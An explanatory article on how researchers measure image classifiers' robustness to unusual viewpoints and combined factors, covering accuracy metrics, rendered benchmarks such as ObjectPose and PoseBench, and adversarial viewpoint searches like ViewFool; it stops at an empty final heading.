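# Measuring how well vision models withstand changes in viewpoint and in several cues at once

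## What does it mean for a vision model to be robust to viewpoint?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, with classes such as "kettle", "bus" or "horse". The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy, is the share of test images for which this answer matches the correct label. Researchers often also report top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among the five with the highest scores. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from large collections of photographs. The best known collection is ImageNet, whose standard benchmark has 1,000 classes.

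A classifier is robust to viewpoint if its accuracy drops little when an object is photographed from an unusual direction or distance. The correct label stays the same, but the image may look very different. The same set of answers can give a robustness score of 75% or 0%, depending on how one combines the results across views.

### The views in training photographs

People usually photograph an object from an ordinary upright view, called its canonical view. *Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, gives the example of a television, which few people would photograph while crouching on the floor behind it. The term "canonical view" comes from psychology. In 1981, Palmer, Rosch and Chase found that people rate some views of a familiar object as better than others and name the object faster from the views they rate higher.

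Photographs on the web show much the same preference. For *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss downloaded 100 to 400 images from Google's image search for each of the twelve categories in the 1981 experiments and sorted them by view. In 11 of the 12 categories, the most frequent view was the one people had preferred in the laboratory, or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most frequent view had the second-best rating. ImageNet has the same bias because its makers gathered the images through search engines. Human checkers then removed images that did not contain the named object, but they were not told to choose particular views.

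Training photographs therefore contain too many canonical views and too few of the others, as *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) points out. Rendering images from 3D models can avoid this imbalance, because the experimenter can spread the views evenly.

The canonical view is an imprecise baseline because it depends on how people are asked to choose it. Blanz, Tarr and colleagues (1996), in *What object attributes determine canonical views?*, let people turn 3D models on a screen. Most people chose an oblique view that showed several sides of the object when asked to pick one for a sales brochure, but many chose a straight front or side view when asked to imagine the object first and then match their mental picture. The brochure view is the relevant one for a classifier that learned from photographs. Still, two benchmarks may use somewhat different "normal"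 views, and their baselines will then differ.

### Describing a viewpoint

Viewpoint is the direction and distance of the camera from the object. The camera can be pictured on the surface of a sphere, pointing inwards at the object in the centre. Azimuth is the angle around the object, which changes as one walks around a parked car. Elevation is the angle above or below the horizontal, and distance is the radius of the sphere. A fourth number, in-plane rotation, is the angle by which the camera tilts about its line of sight.

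In the brochure task of Blanz and colleagues, the typical oblique views of a cow, a car and a chair were 35 to 42 degrees from the front in azimuth and only 8 to 15 degrees above the horizontal. People usually kept in-plane rotation close to zero, setting chairs within 10 degrees of upright in 93% of trials and cars in 85%. But not every object has an upright orientation. *Attribute Descent* (2022) estimated the viewpoints in a collection of real images by adjusting synthetic images to match the collection. Aeroplanes, cars and buses mostly had in-plane rotations below 30 degrees, while knives and skateboards were often strongly tilted.

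Turning an object (changing its pose) has nearly the same effect on its image as moving the camera around it. Moving the camera also changes which part of the room appears behind the object, while turning the object leaves the background the same but changes which surfaces the light falls on.

In-plane rotation, which comes from tilting the camera, has roughly the same effect as turning the finished photograph. The same parts of the object stay visible in a new orientation. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) note in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that an image turned by 90 degrees keeps all its information, because the pixels only change places, though a classifier may still fail on the turned image. A change of azimuth or elevation is an out-of-plane rotation. It hides some surfaces and reveals others, so no operation on a photograph of the front of a television can produce a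 view of its back.

Turned or shifted copies of a photograph are easy to make for a training set, but new out-of-plane views require more photographs or a 3D model. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that researchers have worked hard to make networks insensitive to shifts and rotations of the picture but have rarely studied 3D viewpoint, which is hard to handle from flat images alone.

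Some views may also contain too little information for anyone to identify the object. A tin can seen exactly from one end looks like a disc. Psychologists call a view accidental if a small rotation would change the image qualitatively, as when an aeroplane's wings are seen edge-on and look like lines. A test that covers every viewing direction will include such views, so even an ideal observer may be unable to score 100%.

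### Factors and cues

A factor is a property of the scene or camera that can change without changing what the object is, such as viewpoint, lighting, size or background. A cue is a kind of image evidence that a model can use to name the object, such as its shape, texture, colour or context.

If an experimenter turns a kettle from a view that shows its spout and handle fully to one where the spout points directly away from the camera, only one factor changes, the pose, but several cues change with it. The spout disappears behind the body, the handle shrinks to a narrow strip, and the outline no longer looks much like a kettle's. The steel surface and its colour look much as before, so a model that relies on outline would probably suffer more from the same turn than one that relies on the surface. People seem to avoid this loss when they choose a view. In a study by Blanz and colleagues, participants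 turned a teapot so that neither spout nor handle was hidden. The experimenter thus sets the factors, and the model has to use whatever cues remain. This is why researchers study cues with other kinds of images, including cue conflicts, in which shape and texture point to different classes.

A one-factor test changes one factor and holds the others at their baseline values, for example by turning the kettle under the same lamp on the same table. A combined test changes two or more factors in the same image, so it can reveal an interaction, which is a part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not predict.

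### Measures of robustness

Suppose that a test has $N$ objects and $K$ views of each. Let $c_{ik}$ equal 1 if the model names object $i$ correctly from view $k$, and 0 if it does not. Mean accuracy over views is the share of all images that the model gets right:

$$A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik}$$

Worst-case accuracy over views gives credit for an object only if the model is right from every view:

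$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k} c_{ik}$$

The accuracy gap compares changed conditions with a baseline, usually the canonical view. It is in percentage points, and a loss is negative. The relative drop expresses the same loss as a share of the baseline:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{changed}} - A_{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{changed}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

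Consistency asks whether the answer stays the same across views, whether or not it is correct. With $\hat{y}_{ik}$ for the model's answer on view $k$ of object $i$, one simple version is the share of pairs of views that receive the same answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{ik}=\hat{y}_{il}\right]$$

A model that answers correctly on 9 of 12 views of each of 100 objects is right on 900 of 1,200 images, so its mean accuracy is 75%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0% because it fails on at least one view of every object. If it also names 95 of the 100 objects from a separate canonical photograph of each, its accuracy gap is −20 points and its relative drop is about 21%.

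Suppose a second model is right on all 12 views of 75 objects and wrong on all 12 views of the other 25. Its mean accuracy is again 75%, but its worst-case accuracy is also 75%. Its errors come from failing to recognise 25 objects, not from changes in viewpoint. If it gives each of those objects the same wrong name from every side, its consistency is 100%, while the first model's is between 55% and 59%, depending on whether its three wrong answers per object agree with one another. Consistency is not enough on its own, since a program that answered "kettle" to everything would also score 100%.

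Worst-case accuracy depends heavily on the number of views. A model that failed at random on a quarter of all images would get both of two views right for 56% of objects, but all of twelve views right for only about 3%. Worst-case figures from tests with different numbers of views are therefore not comparable. They also depend on whether the worst view is chosen separately for each object, as in the formula above, or is the single direction with the lowest accuracy across all objects. In the first example, accuracy in that direction would be 75% if the failures were spread evenly over the twelve directions, and 0% if they always fell on the same three.

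Some studies also report a best case. Deitke and colleagues rendered each object from 12 random orientations and counted how often a model was right on at least one of them, as a stand-in for its accuracy on a canonical pose. This is generous because the model has 12 chances. A model with an independent 10% chance of being right on each image would be right at least once for 72% of objects. Subtracting mean accuracy from this best-case figure therefore tends to overstate the loss from a true canonical baseline.

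### Reading a gap beside the baseline

A small gap can mean that a model is robust, or that its accuracy on canonical views was already low. A classifier with 12% accuracy on canonical views cannot lose more than 12 points. If its accuracy falls to 8%, the gap is only −4 points, although it has lost a third of its correct answers.

The problem also arises with good models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller gap, and they would call it more robust. But the second is still slightly more accurate under the changed conditions, which may be all that a user cares about.

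Their solution is to ask what accuracy one would expect under the changed conditions, given the baseline. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to standard ImageNet models, relating accuracy on the ordinary test set to accuracy on the changed one, and defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{base}}(f)\right)$$

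A positive $\rho$ does not guarantee a better model. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained on adversarial examples, which are images with small perturbations designed to cause errors. They used sets of nearly identical video frames and scored each network on its worst frame in each set. On one such dataset, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the curve. Yet among networks of one common design, ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average. The networks lost less accuracy than their baseline accuracy predicted, but the baseline had fallen so far that they were less accurate both there and on the worst frames. A gap between two accuracies is therefore best read alongside the accuracies themselves.

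### Invariance and equivariance

The measures so far use only the final answer. Inside a network, each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and these can respond to a change of view in different ways. A feature is invariant if it ignores the change. It is equivariant if it changes in a predictable way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$ and $g$ for a transformation of the image, such as a flip. The features are equivariant if there is a map $M_g$, the same for all images, such that

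$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x)$$

Invariance is the special case in which $M_g$ does nothing, so that $\phi(gx) \approx \phi(x)$. For example, an image's average brightness is invariant to a left-right flip. An older type of feature, which records the directions of edges in each small patch, is equivariant to the flip because flipping the image only reorders the feature's values, in the same way for every image. Lenc and Vedaldi also want $M_g$ to be simple, preferably linear, because otherwise any features from which one could reconstruct the image would count as equivariant.

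Equivariance to 3D viewpoint can only be approximate, because an image doesn't show all sides of an object. If two kettles look identical from the front but one has a dent in the back, their front views give the same image and so the same features. After half a turn, the images differ, and no map from the front-view features can predict both. The network has to rely on what similar objects usually look like from behind.

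Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, split a network's features into two halves and trained it on 50 renderings of each of 52,472 objects. They trained the first half to be invariant, staying the same between two views of an object, and the second half to be equivariant, changing by a linear map that depended on the rotation between the views. The first half is suited to naming the object and the second to estimating how far it has turned. They found that earlier methods that aimed at equivariance without such a split often became invariant instead.

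A classifier that is robust to viewpoint must give the same answer as an object turns, but its features may change considerably, provided that the last step of the network still separates kettles from teapots. Stable features are also not enough for robustness, since a feature that never changes is useless for telling objects apart. Evidence about features alone therefore needs careful interpretation. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, had more stable features across views than the other networks in its comparison. The task was segmentation, which means marking out regions of an image, and a lead in segmentation may or may not carry over to naming the object.

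## How much accuracy do models lose when only the viewpoint changes?

Researchers usually measure this loss on images rendered from 3D models. For example, they load a model of a jeep into a rendering program, set it upright, and fix the lighting, background and camera. They render one image as the baseline, then turn the jeep a few degrees at a time about one axis, rendering an image at each step, until it has made a full turn. Only the pose differs between these images, so this is a one-factor test. A classifier then names the object in each image, and the researchers plot its accuracy, averaged over many objects, against the angle to see where recognition begins to fail.

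An object can rotate around three axes. Yaw turns it as a turntable would, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll leans it to one side. A photographer could imitate yaw by walking around a real jeep, but would need a crane to imitate pitch or roll.

### Turning one object at a time

Alcorn and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *Strike (with) a Pose*, and later researchers borrowed their design. In that test, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, two standard networks of the time, both misclassified most of the poses. Leinberger's master's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (2026), which has its own rendered test, cites median failure rates above 80% for Inception-v3 when the objects rotated.

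Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested a larger sample of 38 networks, including the most accurate ones then available to the public. Their dataset, ObjectPose, has one object for each of 17 ImageNet classes, such as airliner, park bench, forklift and hammerhead shark. They rotated each object about one axis at a time against two photographs of its usual surroundings and a plain grey background. The total of 27,540 images works out to one every 2 degrees for each combination of object, axis and background. Poses within 10 degrees of upright form the baseline, and all others count as unusual.

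Abbas and Deny included an object only if ResNet-50 named it correctly in more than 90% of the near-upright images. Baseline accuracy is therefore high, and a network that fails on a rotated object can usually recognise the same object upright. A high baseline also leaves more room for accuracy to fall, so the losses may be larger than they would be for randomly chosen objects.

The networks lost an average of 29.5 points of accuracy when objects were not upright. Losses ranged from 14.5 points for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large network, to 45.5 points for the worst network. The amount of training data mattered more than the type of network or whether it learned with labels, both of which made little difference. Networks trained on the standard ImageNet set of about a million images generally did worst, those trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better, and most of those trained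 on hundreds of millions of images or more did best. The exception was CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions using 400 million pairs but, unlike the best networks, had no further training on ImageNet's classes.

More training data did not guarantee higher accuracy. The SWAG family of networks trained on 3.6 billion images, twelve times as many as Noisy Student, but did not beat it. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of its images, while SWAG's included only crops and flips. Network size also mattered, since a smaller network trained the same way as Noisy Student did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images.

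### Why a quarter turn is worst

Accuracy fell as the objects turned away from upright and was lowest near 90 degrees. Every network was most fragile there when the rotation was out of plane. This is probably because a quarter turn can show the camera an end or the top of the object, whose outline may be entirely different, whereas a half turn shows the opposite side, whose outline is nearly the same but mirrored. The best network's errors fit this explanation. It mistook a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield, and a cannon in the same position for a harp or a guillotine.

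Some of these poses hide the features needed to identify the object. When the hammerhead shark's head was out of view, the network classified it as another kind of shark, and Abbas and Deny think a person would have made the same mistake. Other mistakes, such as confusing a bicycle with a unicycle, seemed avoidable to them. They based this on their own review of the failures and did not test people on the images.

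Most networks lost slightly less accuracy on in-plane rotations than on out-of-plane ones. Abbas and Deny also compared turning only the object, against an upright background, with turning the whole picture. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, but the best networks did better when the whole picture turned. Abbas and Deny infer that weaker networks draw on the upright background, while the best ones suffer from the mismatch between it and the tilted object. Two other results support this inference. Weaker networks lost accuracy when only the background turned, and only the best networks improved on ObjectPose when plain grey replaced the background photographs.

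Part of the accuracy that the best networks lose on ObjectPose therefore comes from the changed relation between the object and its surroundings, not from pose alone. For example, a forklift lying on its side in a level warehouse is in an unusual pose and is also tilted relative to the room around it.

ObjectPose also covers only a small part of all possible poses, since it rotates each object about a single axis. When Abbas and Deny combined yaw, pitch and roll in the same image, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points, depending on the network. They used the grey background for this comparison, so the extra loss cannot come from a mismatch between the object and the scene. The average drop of 29.5 points probably understates how much accuracy models would lose on arbitrary poses.

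### Random orientations

Deitke and colleagues ran the test mentioned earlier, with 12 random orientations per object, on seven versions of CLIP. The test is much broader than ObjectPose, with about 47,000 objects in 1,156 categories, all on a plain background.

The version that did best on random views named 32.9% of them correctly, and it named 52.1% of the objects correctly from at least one of the 12 views. Across the seven versions, the difference between these two figures ranged from 17.8 to 23.3 percentage points.

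These numbers include objects that the models never labeled correctly from any side, which make up about half of the total. Viewpoint is probably not the main reason for those failures. A model may not have learned the category, or it may score one of the other 1,155 labels higher. Dividing the first figure by the second excludes these objects and gives the share of views on which a model is right among the objects it labels correctly from at least one side. This share is 49% for the weakest version, or about 6 of 12 views, and 64% for the largest, or nearly 8 of 12.

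By the same calculation, a larger network named about as many objects as a smaller one, but from more views. Deitke and colleagues tested a small and a very large version of a network, both trained on the same two billion image-caption pairs. Each named about 50% of the objects from at least one view. The small version was right on 54% of the views of those objects, and the large one on 64%.

### Pretrained encoders in 2026

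The networks in these tests date from 2022 or earlier. Many newer systems reuse the features of a pretrained encoder, a network that has already learned from a very large image collection. Two prominent encoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3, learned from unlabeled images.

Leinberger tested such encoders in an August 2026 thesis. It is student work, but it covers recent models and reports results for each factor separately. Leinberger took three 3D models from each of 55 everyday categories and rendered them in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. The main dataset varies five factors: camera position (front, back, left, right or above), surface material, background, light colour and fog.

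DINOv2 and DINOv3 produce features rather than class names, so Leinberger's program compares the features of each rendered image with those of labelled ImageNet photographs and takes a vote among the labels of the most similar ones. ResNet-50, the older network in the comparison, predicts the class directly. Accuracy by camera position, in per cent, was as follows:

| Camera position | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | ResNet-50 |
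|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 43.8 | 44.4 | 18.6 |
| Right | 35.6 | 45.0 | 8.1 |
| Left | 37.5 | 43.1 | 9.4 |
| Back | 28.1 | 31.3 | 11.3 |
| Above | 18.1 | 21.9 | 1.9 |

All three models did worst from above. DINOv3-L was as accurate from the sides as from the front, but it lost 13 points from the back and 22.5 from above. Even when Leinberger accepted any answer from the right broad category, DINOv2-L's accuracy fell from 59.7% at the front to 25.5% above, so the drop isn't just confusion between similar classes, such as two kinds of chair.

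ResNet-50 loses the fewest points between the front view and the view from above (16.7), but only because its front-view accuracy was already so low. It loses 90% of that accuracy, compared with 59% for DINOv2-L and 51% for DINOv3-L. These figures contradict Leinberger's statement at one point that DINOv2-L and ResNet-50 are equally vulnerable to the view from above in proportional terms.

Leinberger notes that a chair, a table and a dishwasher can look much alike from above, so some of the lost accuracy may be impossible for any model to recover. The nearest-neighbour vote can also succeed only if ImageNet contains photographs that resemble the rendered view. If it has few pictures of chairs from above, the vote will fail even if the encoder's features are good. None of the five cameras sees the object obliquely, so the baseline is not quite a canonical view.

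### Is viewpoint the most damaging factor?

Leinberger ranks the five factors by the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy as each factor changes in turn. For DINOv2-L, the gap is 25.6 points for camera position, 21.3 for material, 7.5 for background, 4.4 for the colour of the light and 1.9 for fog. The order is the same for ResNet-50, but its gaps for material (15.6 points) and background (14.4) are close.

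Camera position ranks first because of a single view, the one from above. Without it, the range for DINOv2-L would be under 16 points, well below the range for material. For DINOv3-L, camera position and material tie at 23.1 points even with that view included. A factor's range also depends on which values the experimenter tested. Leinberger's materials include glass and camouflage, and a milder selection would have moved material down the list. The ranking is therefore a fair summary of these images, but it doesn't establish which factor matters most in general.

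The smallest effects may be due to chance. Each figure is based on 160 images, so the 1.9 points that DINOv2-L gained in fog correspond to three images, while the loss for views from above corresponds to about 41.

Leinberger changed the five factors one at a time. One passage of the thesis calls the main dataset a balanced factorial combination, which would mean that every camera position appears with every material, background and light. But a later passage describes changing one factor at a time, and the results agree with it. DINOv2-L scores 43.8% for the front view, the original material, the default background, natural light and no fog, because these are all the same 160 images. The main dataset can therefore show how much accuracy models lose when each factor changes alone, but not how the factors interact.

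A second dataset does cross two factors, surface and camera position. Leinberger rendered every object in several colours of plain plastic from all five positions. Two comparisons in the thesis are hard to reconcile. In one, DINOv2-L falls from 48.1% with the original surfaces to about 31% in plastic, which suggests that losing the surface texture greatly reduces accuracy. In the other, which compares surfaces at each position, plastic makes almost no difference, with an average over the five positions of 32.9% in plastic and 32.6% with the original surfaces.

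The two accounts would be consistent if the 48.1% figure came from the front view alone and the figure for plastic was averaged over all five positions. Most of the apparent accuracy loss from plastic would then be due to viewpoint. Leinberger reads the second comparison as a sign that the effects of viewpoint and plastic are not additive, perhaps because viewpoint has already lowered accuracy as far as it can. That conclusion is premature until we know how much accuracy models lose from plastic alone.

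### Keeping track of pose is a different skill

Several recent tests assess an encoder's features directly, without requiring it to name objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025), mentioned earlier for the stability of DINOv3's features, uses real photographs of objects in 15 categories, taken at angles up to 90 degrees apart. A program stores the features of small patches from labelled photographs, then labels each patch of a new photograph using the labels of the 30 most similar stored patches. The score measures how well the resulting regions overlap with the true ones, with 1 being perfect.

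In the easiest version, the program has stored views at four angles, and the new photographs fall between them. In the hardest, it has only one stored angle. DINOv3 scored highest of the seven encoders in both, with 0.81 in the easiest and 0.77 in the hardest. CLIP dropped from 0.76 to 0.70, and TIPS dropped the most, from 0.67 to 0.46. With a single stored angle, scores fell fastest over the first few steps away from it and then levelled off, with no sign of the sharp low point at 90 degrees that ObjectPose found.

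DINOv3 looks far steadier here than in Leinberger's test, but differences between the tasks could explain this. The stored photographs come from the same collection as the new ones, whereas Leinberger's program had to match renderings to ImageNet. Angles are measured from the first frame of each recording, which may not be a canonical view. The test also measures how well an encoder can mark out an object from one of 15 categories, and choosing among 15 names is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

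*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tests whether an encoder's features preserve an object's pose. It contains 125 objects, each rendered in 162 known poses. Given a new image of one of these objects, a program ranks the object's 162 renderings by how similar their features are to the image's. An encoder scores well if the top-ranked renderings show nearly the same pose as the new image.

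The 31 encoders handled this task well when the new image was a rendering. On average, only about 8% of the top five matches were more than 90 degrees away from the true pose. With real photographs, the figure rose to 44%. A network's size was a poor guide to its performance. A DINOv3 network with 21 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) scored 0.777 on photographs, and a DINOv2 network with 1.1 billion scored 0.771. That difference is too small to be meaningful, even though the DINOv2 network is about fifty times the size.

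All 162 candidates in PoseBench show the right object, so the benchmark tests whether an encoder can find the pose, not whether it can recognize the object. An encoder could find the pose of a kettle perfectly and still confuse kettles with teapots, while one whose features ignored pose could name every object correctly and do no better than chance in PoseBench.

The layers of a network seem to differ in this respect. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, borrowed a task from psychology. They gave encoders pairs of images in which the second showed either the same object from a new angle or its mirror image, and trained a small classifier on the features to tell the two cases apart. The middle layers usually gave the best results, and most encoders lost much of the information towards the end. Yeasmin and colleagues also found that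 22 of their 31 encoders did best on renderings about 45% of the way through the network, though the best layer for photographs was usually deeper. A final layer that discards pose may still be suitable for naming objects.

Tests of pose information can disagree. Mason and colleagues found that MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, failed at every layer. But in PoseBench, a version of MAE was the best encoder for 41 of the 125 objects when the new images were renderings. One possible reason is that Mason and colleagues averaged the features over the whole image, while PoseBench compares small patches, which keep more local detail.

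Leinberger goes further and argues that DINOv2's features stay stable as the camera moves even though its accuracy collapses, but the evidence does not show this. The evidence is a score that compares how the features of different objects change when the camera makes the same move. It is 1 if they all shift in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. DINOv2-L's score of 0.106 means that different objects' features shift in different directions, but they could still shift a long way.

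### Do the renderings look too artificial?

A network trained on photographs might fail on a rendered image because the image looks artificial rather than because of the object's pose. The usual control is the same object rendered in its canonical view, with an equally artificial surface, lighting and background. If the network correctly names a jeep when it is upright but not when it is turned, the artificial look alone cannot explain the failure.

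This reply works well for ObjectPose, where ResNet-50 had to name each upright object correctly more than 90% of the time, but it is much weaker for Leinberger's images. DINOv2-L reaches 81.1% on ImageNet photographs but only 43.8% on the rendered front views, a bigger drop than when the camera moves from front to above. The choice of objects and categories may explain some of this drop. Still, if a network already classifies the front view with low confidence, a change in viewpoint that would not have caused an error in a photograph may cause one in a render. The control removes the separate effect of the artificial look, but not any interaction between the look and the pose.

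Some poses may also be more artificial than others. A 3D modeler may spend little effort on a car's underside, and a tilted object pasted onto a level scene is less plausible than an upright one. The control does not correct for either problem, because both get worse as the object turns.

Photographs offer a partial check on results from renderings. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from a collection filmed by people walking around everyday objects, and compared models' accuracy on these images with their accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 10 categories. The average loss was only 5.2 points, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both sets. Abbas and Deny suggest that the people filming did not capture very unusual views. That is plausible, since they are unlikely to have turned large objects such as benches upside down. But the loss would also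 be small if renderings exaggerate the problem, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The two sets also show different objects in different places, so they differ in more than viewpoint.

Leinberger also checks whether models rank in the same order on renderings and photographs, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The main rendered dataset had a correlation of 0.83 with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects from varied viewpoints, and 0.84 with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them. Its correlation with the ordinary ImageNet test was only 0.60. So a model's rank on the renderings predicts its rank on difficult photographs better than its rank on easy ones.

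The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns accuracy over all five factors together, not viewpoint alone. Many of the entries are also versions of the same few encoders, so they are not independent evidence. A rank correlation also does not measure how much accuracy the models lose. Two tests could rank the models identically even if turning the objects lowered accuracy by 5 points in one and 30 in the other.

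## How are the viewpoints a model handles worst found?

The tests described so far use views chosen in advance, such as every 2 degrees about one axis or 12 random orientations, so they can miss regions where a model fails. Suppose a classifier names a kettle correctly from everywhere except one patch that makes up 1% of all viewing directions. Its mean accuracy on the kettle is 99%, but it would misname the kettle in every frame from a security camera mounted in that patch. A test with 12 random views would miss the patch 89% of the time, and one with 100 would miss it 37% of the time.

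Researchers use a search to find the viewpoints a model handles worst, because a grid fine enough to find them would need too many images. A camera can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, and trying ten values for each of these six numbers would take a million images per object. A search program instead renders a few views, checks where the classifier does badly, and renders more views near those.

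Such a search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Finding a bad view proves that the model can fail on the object, but a weak search may miss bad views that exist. Worst-case figures therefore depend on the search method as well as on the number of views.

### How ViewFool searches

Earlier searches of this kind needed a 3D model of the object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that stores the appearance of one object and can be built from ordinary photographs. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving most weight to dense points with nothing in front of them. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match about 100 images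 taken from known positions. The network can then draw the object from new positions.

The next step is to describe the camera by six numbers, $v = [\psi, \theta, \phi, \Delta_x, \Delta_y, \Delta_z]$, where the first three are rotation angles and the last three are shifts. Dong and colleagues let $\psi$ cover a full circle but kept $\theta$ within 30 degrees of zero and $\phi$ between 20 and 160 degrees so that people could still recognise the object.

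ViewFool then looks for a probability distribution $p(v)$ over camera settings, not for one bad setting:

$$\max_{p(v)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(\mathcal{R}(v)),\,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p(v))\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(v)$ is the image the NeRF renders from viewpoint $v$, $f$ is the classifier and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score, and $\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}$ is the average over viewpoints sampled from $p$. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p(v)) = -\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}[\log p(v)]$ is higher when $p$ is more spread out, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy relative to the loss.

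Without the entropy term, the best choice of $p$ would put all its weight on the single worst view, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. A single view is of limited use, since nobody can place a real camera at exactly that setting and the error may come from a flaw in the NeRF's rendering. A broad region of bad views is less sensitive to both problems.

To keep the camera within its limits, ViewFool draws six numbers $u$ from a bell curve and converts them to camera settings:

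$$v = a\tanh(u)+b,\qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2 I)$$

The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ stretch and shift that range to fit the limits. The search only has to adjust the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the bell curve. The direct method would be to work backwards through the renderer to see how each should change, but for a picture of 400 by 400 pixels this takes more than 300 gigabytes of memory. ViewFool instead estimates the direction of change from samples:

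$$\nabla_{\mu,\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\cdot\nabla_{\mu,\sigma}\log\mathcal{N}(u;\mu,\sigma^2 I)\big]$$

The program draws 50 viewpoints, renders them, and moves the bell curve towards those with the highest loss. It repeats this 100 times, for a total of 5,000 renderings per object. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a model whose internals are secret.

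### What the search found

Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 3D models of objects from ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 was wrong on 54.0% of random views within the limits and on 88.8% of views from the distribution that the search found. The rates for ViT-B/16, a transformer network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, were 47.5% and 82.1%. These rates include errors on objects that the model would misname from any side. ResNet-50 was already wrong on about 19% of the images used to build the NeRFs.

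Changes in the direction of view caused most of the failures. Searching over rotations alone made ResNet-50 fail 84.3% of the time, close to the 88.8% reached by searching over rotations and camera shifts together. Searching over shifts alone reached 55.2%.

The entropy term worked as intended. Raising its weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 widened the spread of $\psi$ from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees but lowered the failure rate only from 92.0% to 88.8%, so ResNet-50's errors cover whole regions of viewpoints.

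Flaws in the NeRFs explain few of the failures. At the centre of each distribution, ResNet-50 was wrong on 98 of the 100 NeRF pictures and on 91 of the 100 images of the original objects. Dong and colleagues also photographed eight real objects with a phone, ran the search, and filmed each object from around the worst viewpoint. ResNet-50 failed on at least 81% of the video frames for seven of the eight, mistaking a school bus for a harmonica and a pineapple for a plate. It never failed on the eighth, an orange, probably because an orange looks much the same from every side.

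### Several clusters for one object

A single bell curve has one peak, so ViewFool tends to settle on one cluster of bad views even if the object has several. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduced GMVFool, which uses a weighted mixture of $K$ bell curves:

$$p(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\mathcal{N}(u\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2 I),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k=1$$

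The search keeps the same objective but adjusts the weights $\omega_k$ along with the means and spreads. If an object has fewer than $K$ clusters, the spare curves overlap with others or lose their weight.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of that work. With five curves, GMVFool fooled ResNet-50 on 91.6% of sampled views, compared with 91.5% for ViewFool, but its distributions were much broader. It also took 3 minutes per object instead of 8 hours, partly because it used a faster kind of NeRF.

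The same comparison includes random views, and it shows how much an average can hide. The figures are failure rates in per cent:

| Model | Random views | Views found by ViewFool |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2 | 95.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 91.5 |
| DeiT-B | 32.3 | 80.4 |
| Swin-B | 19.9 | 73.9 |

The transformer Swin-B is wrong on a fifth of random views, but about three times in four in the regions the search found. Its lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 44 points on random views to 18 in those regions. The four models keep the same order in both columns, so random views rank them correctly but greatly understate how badly the better ones can fail.

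### ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+

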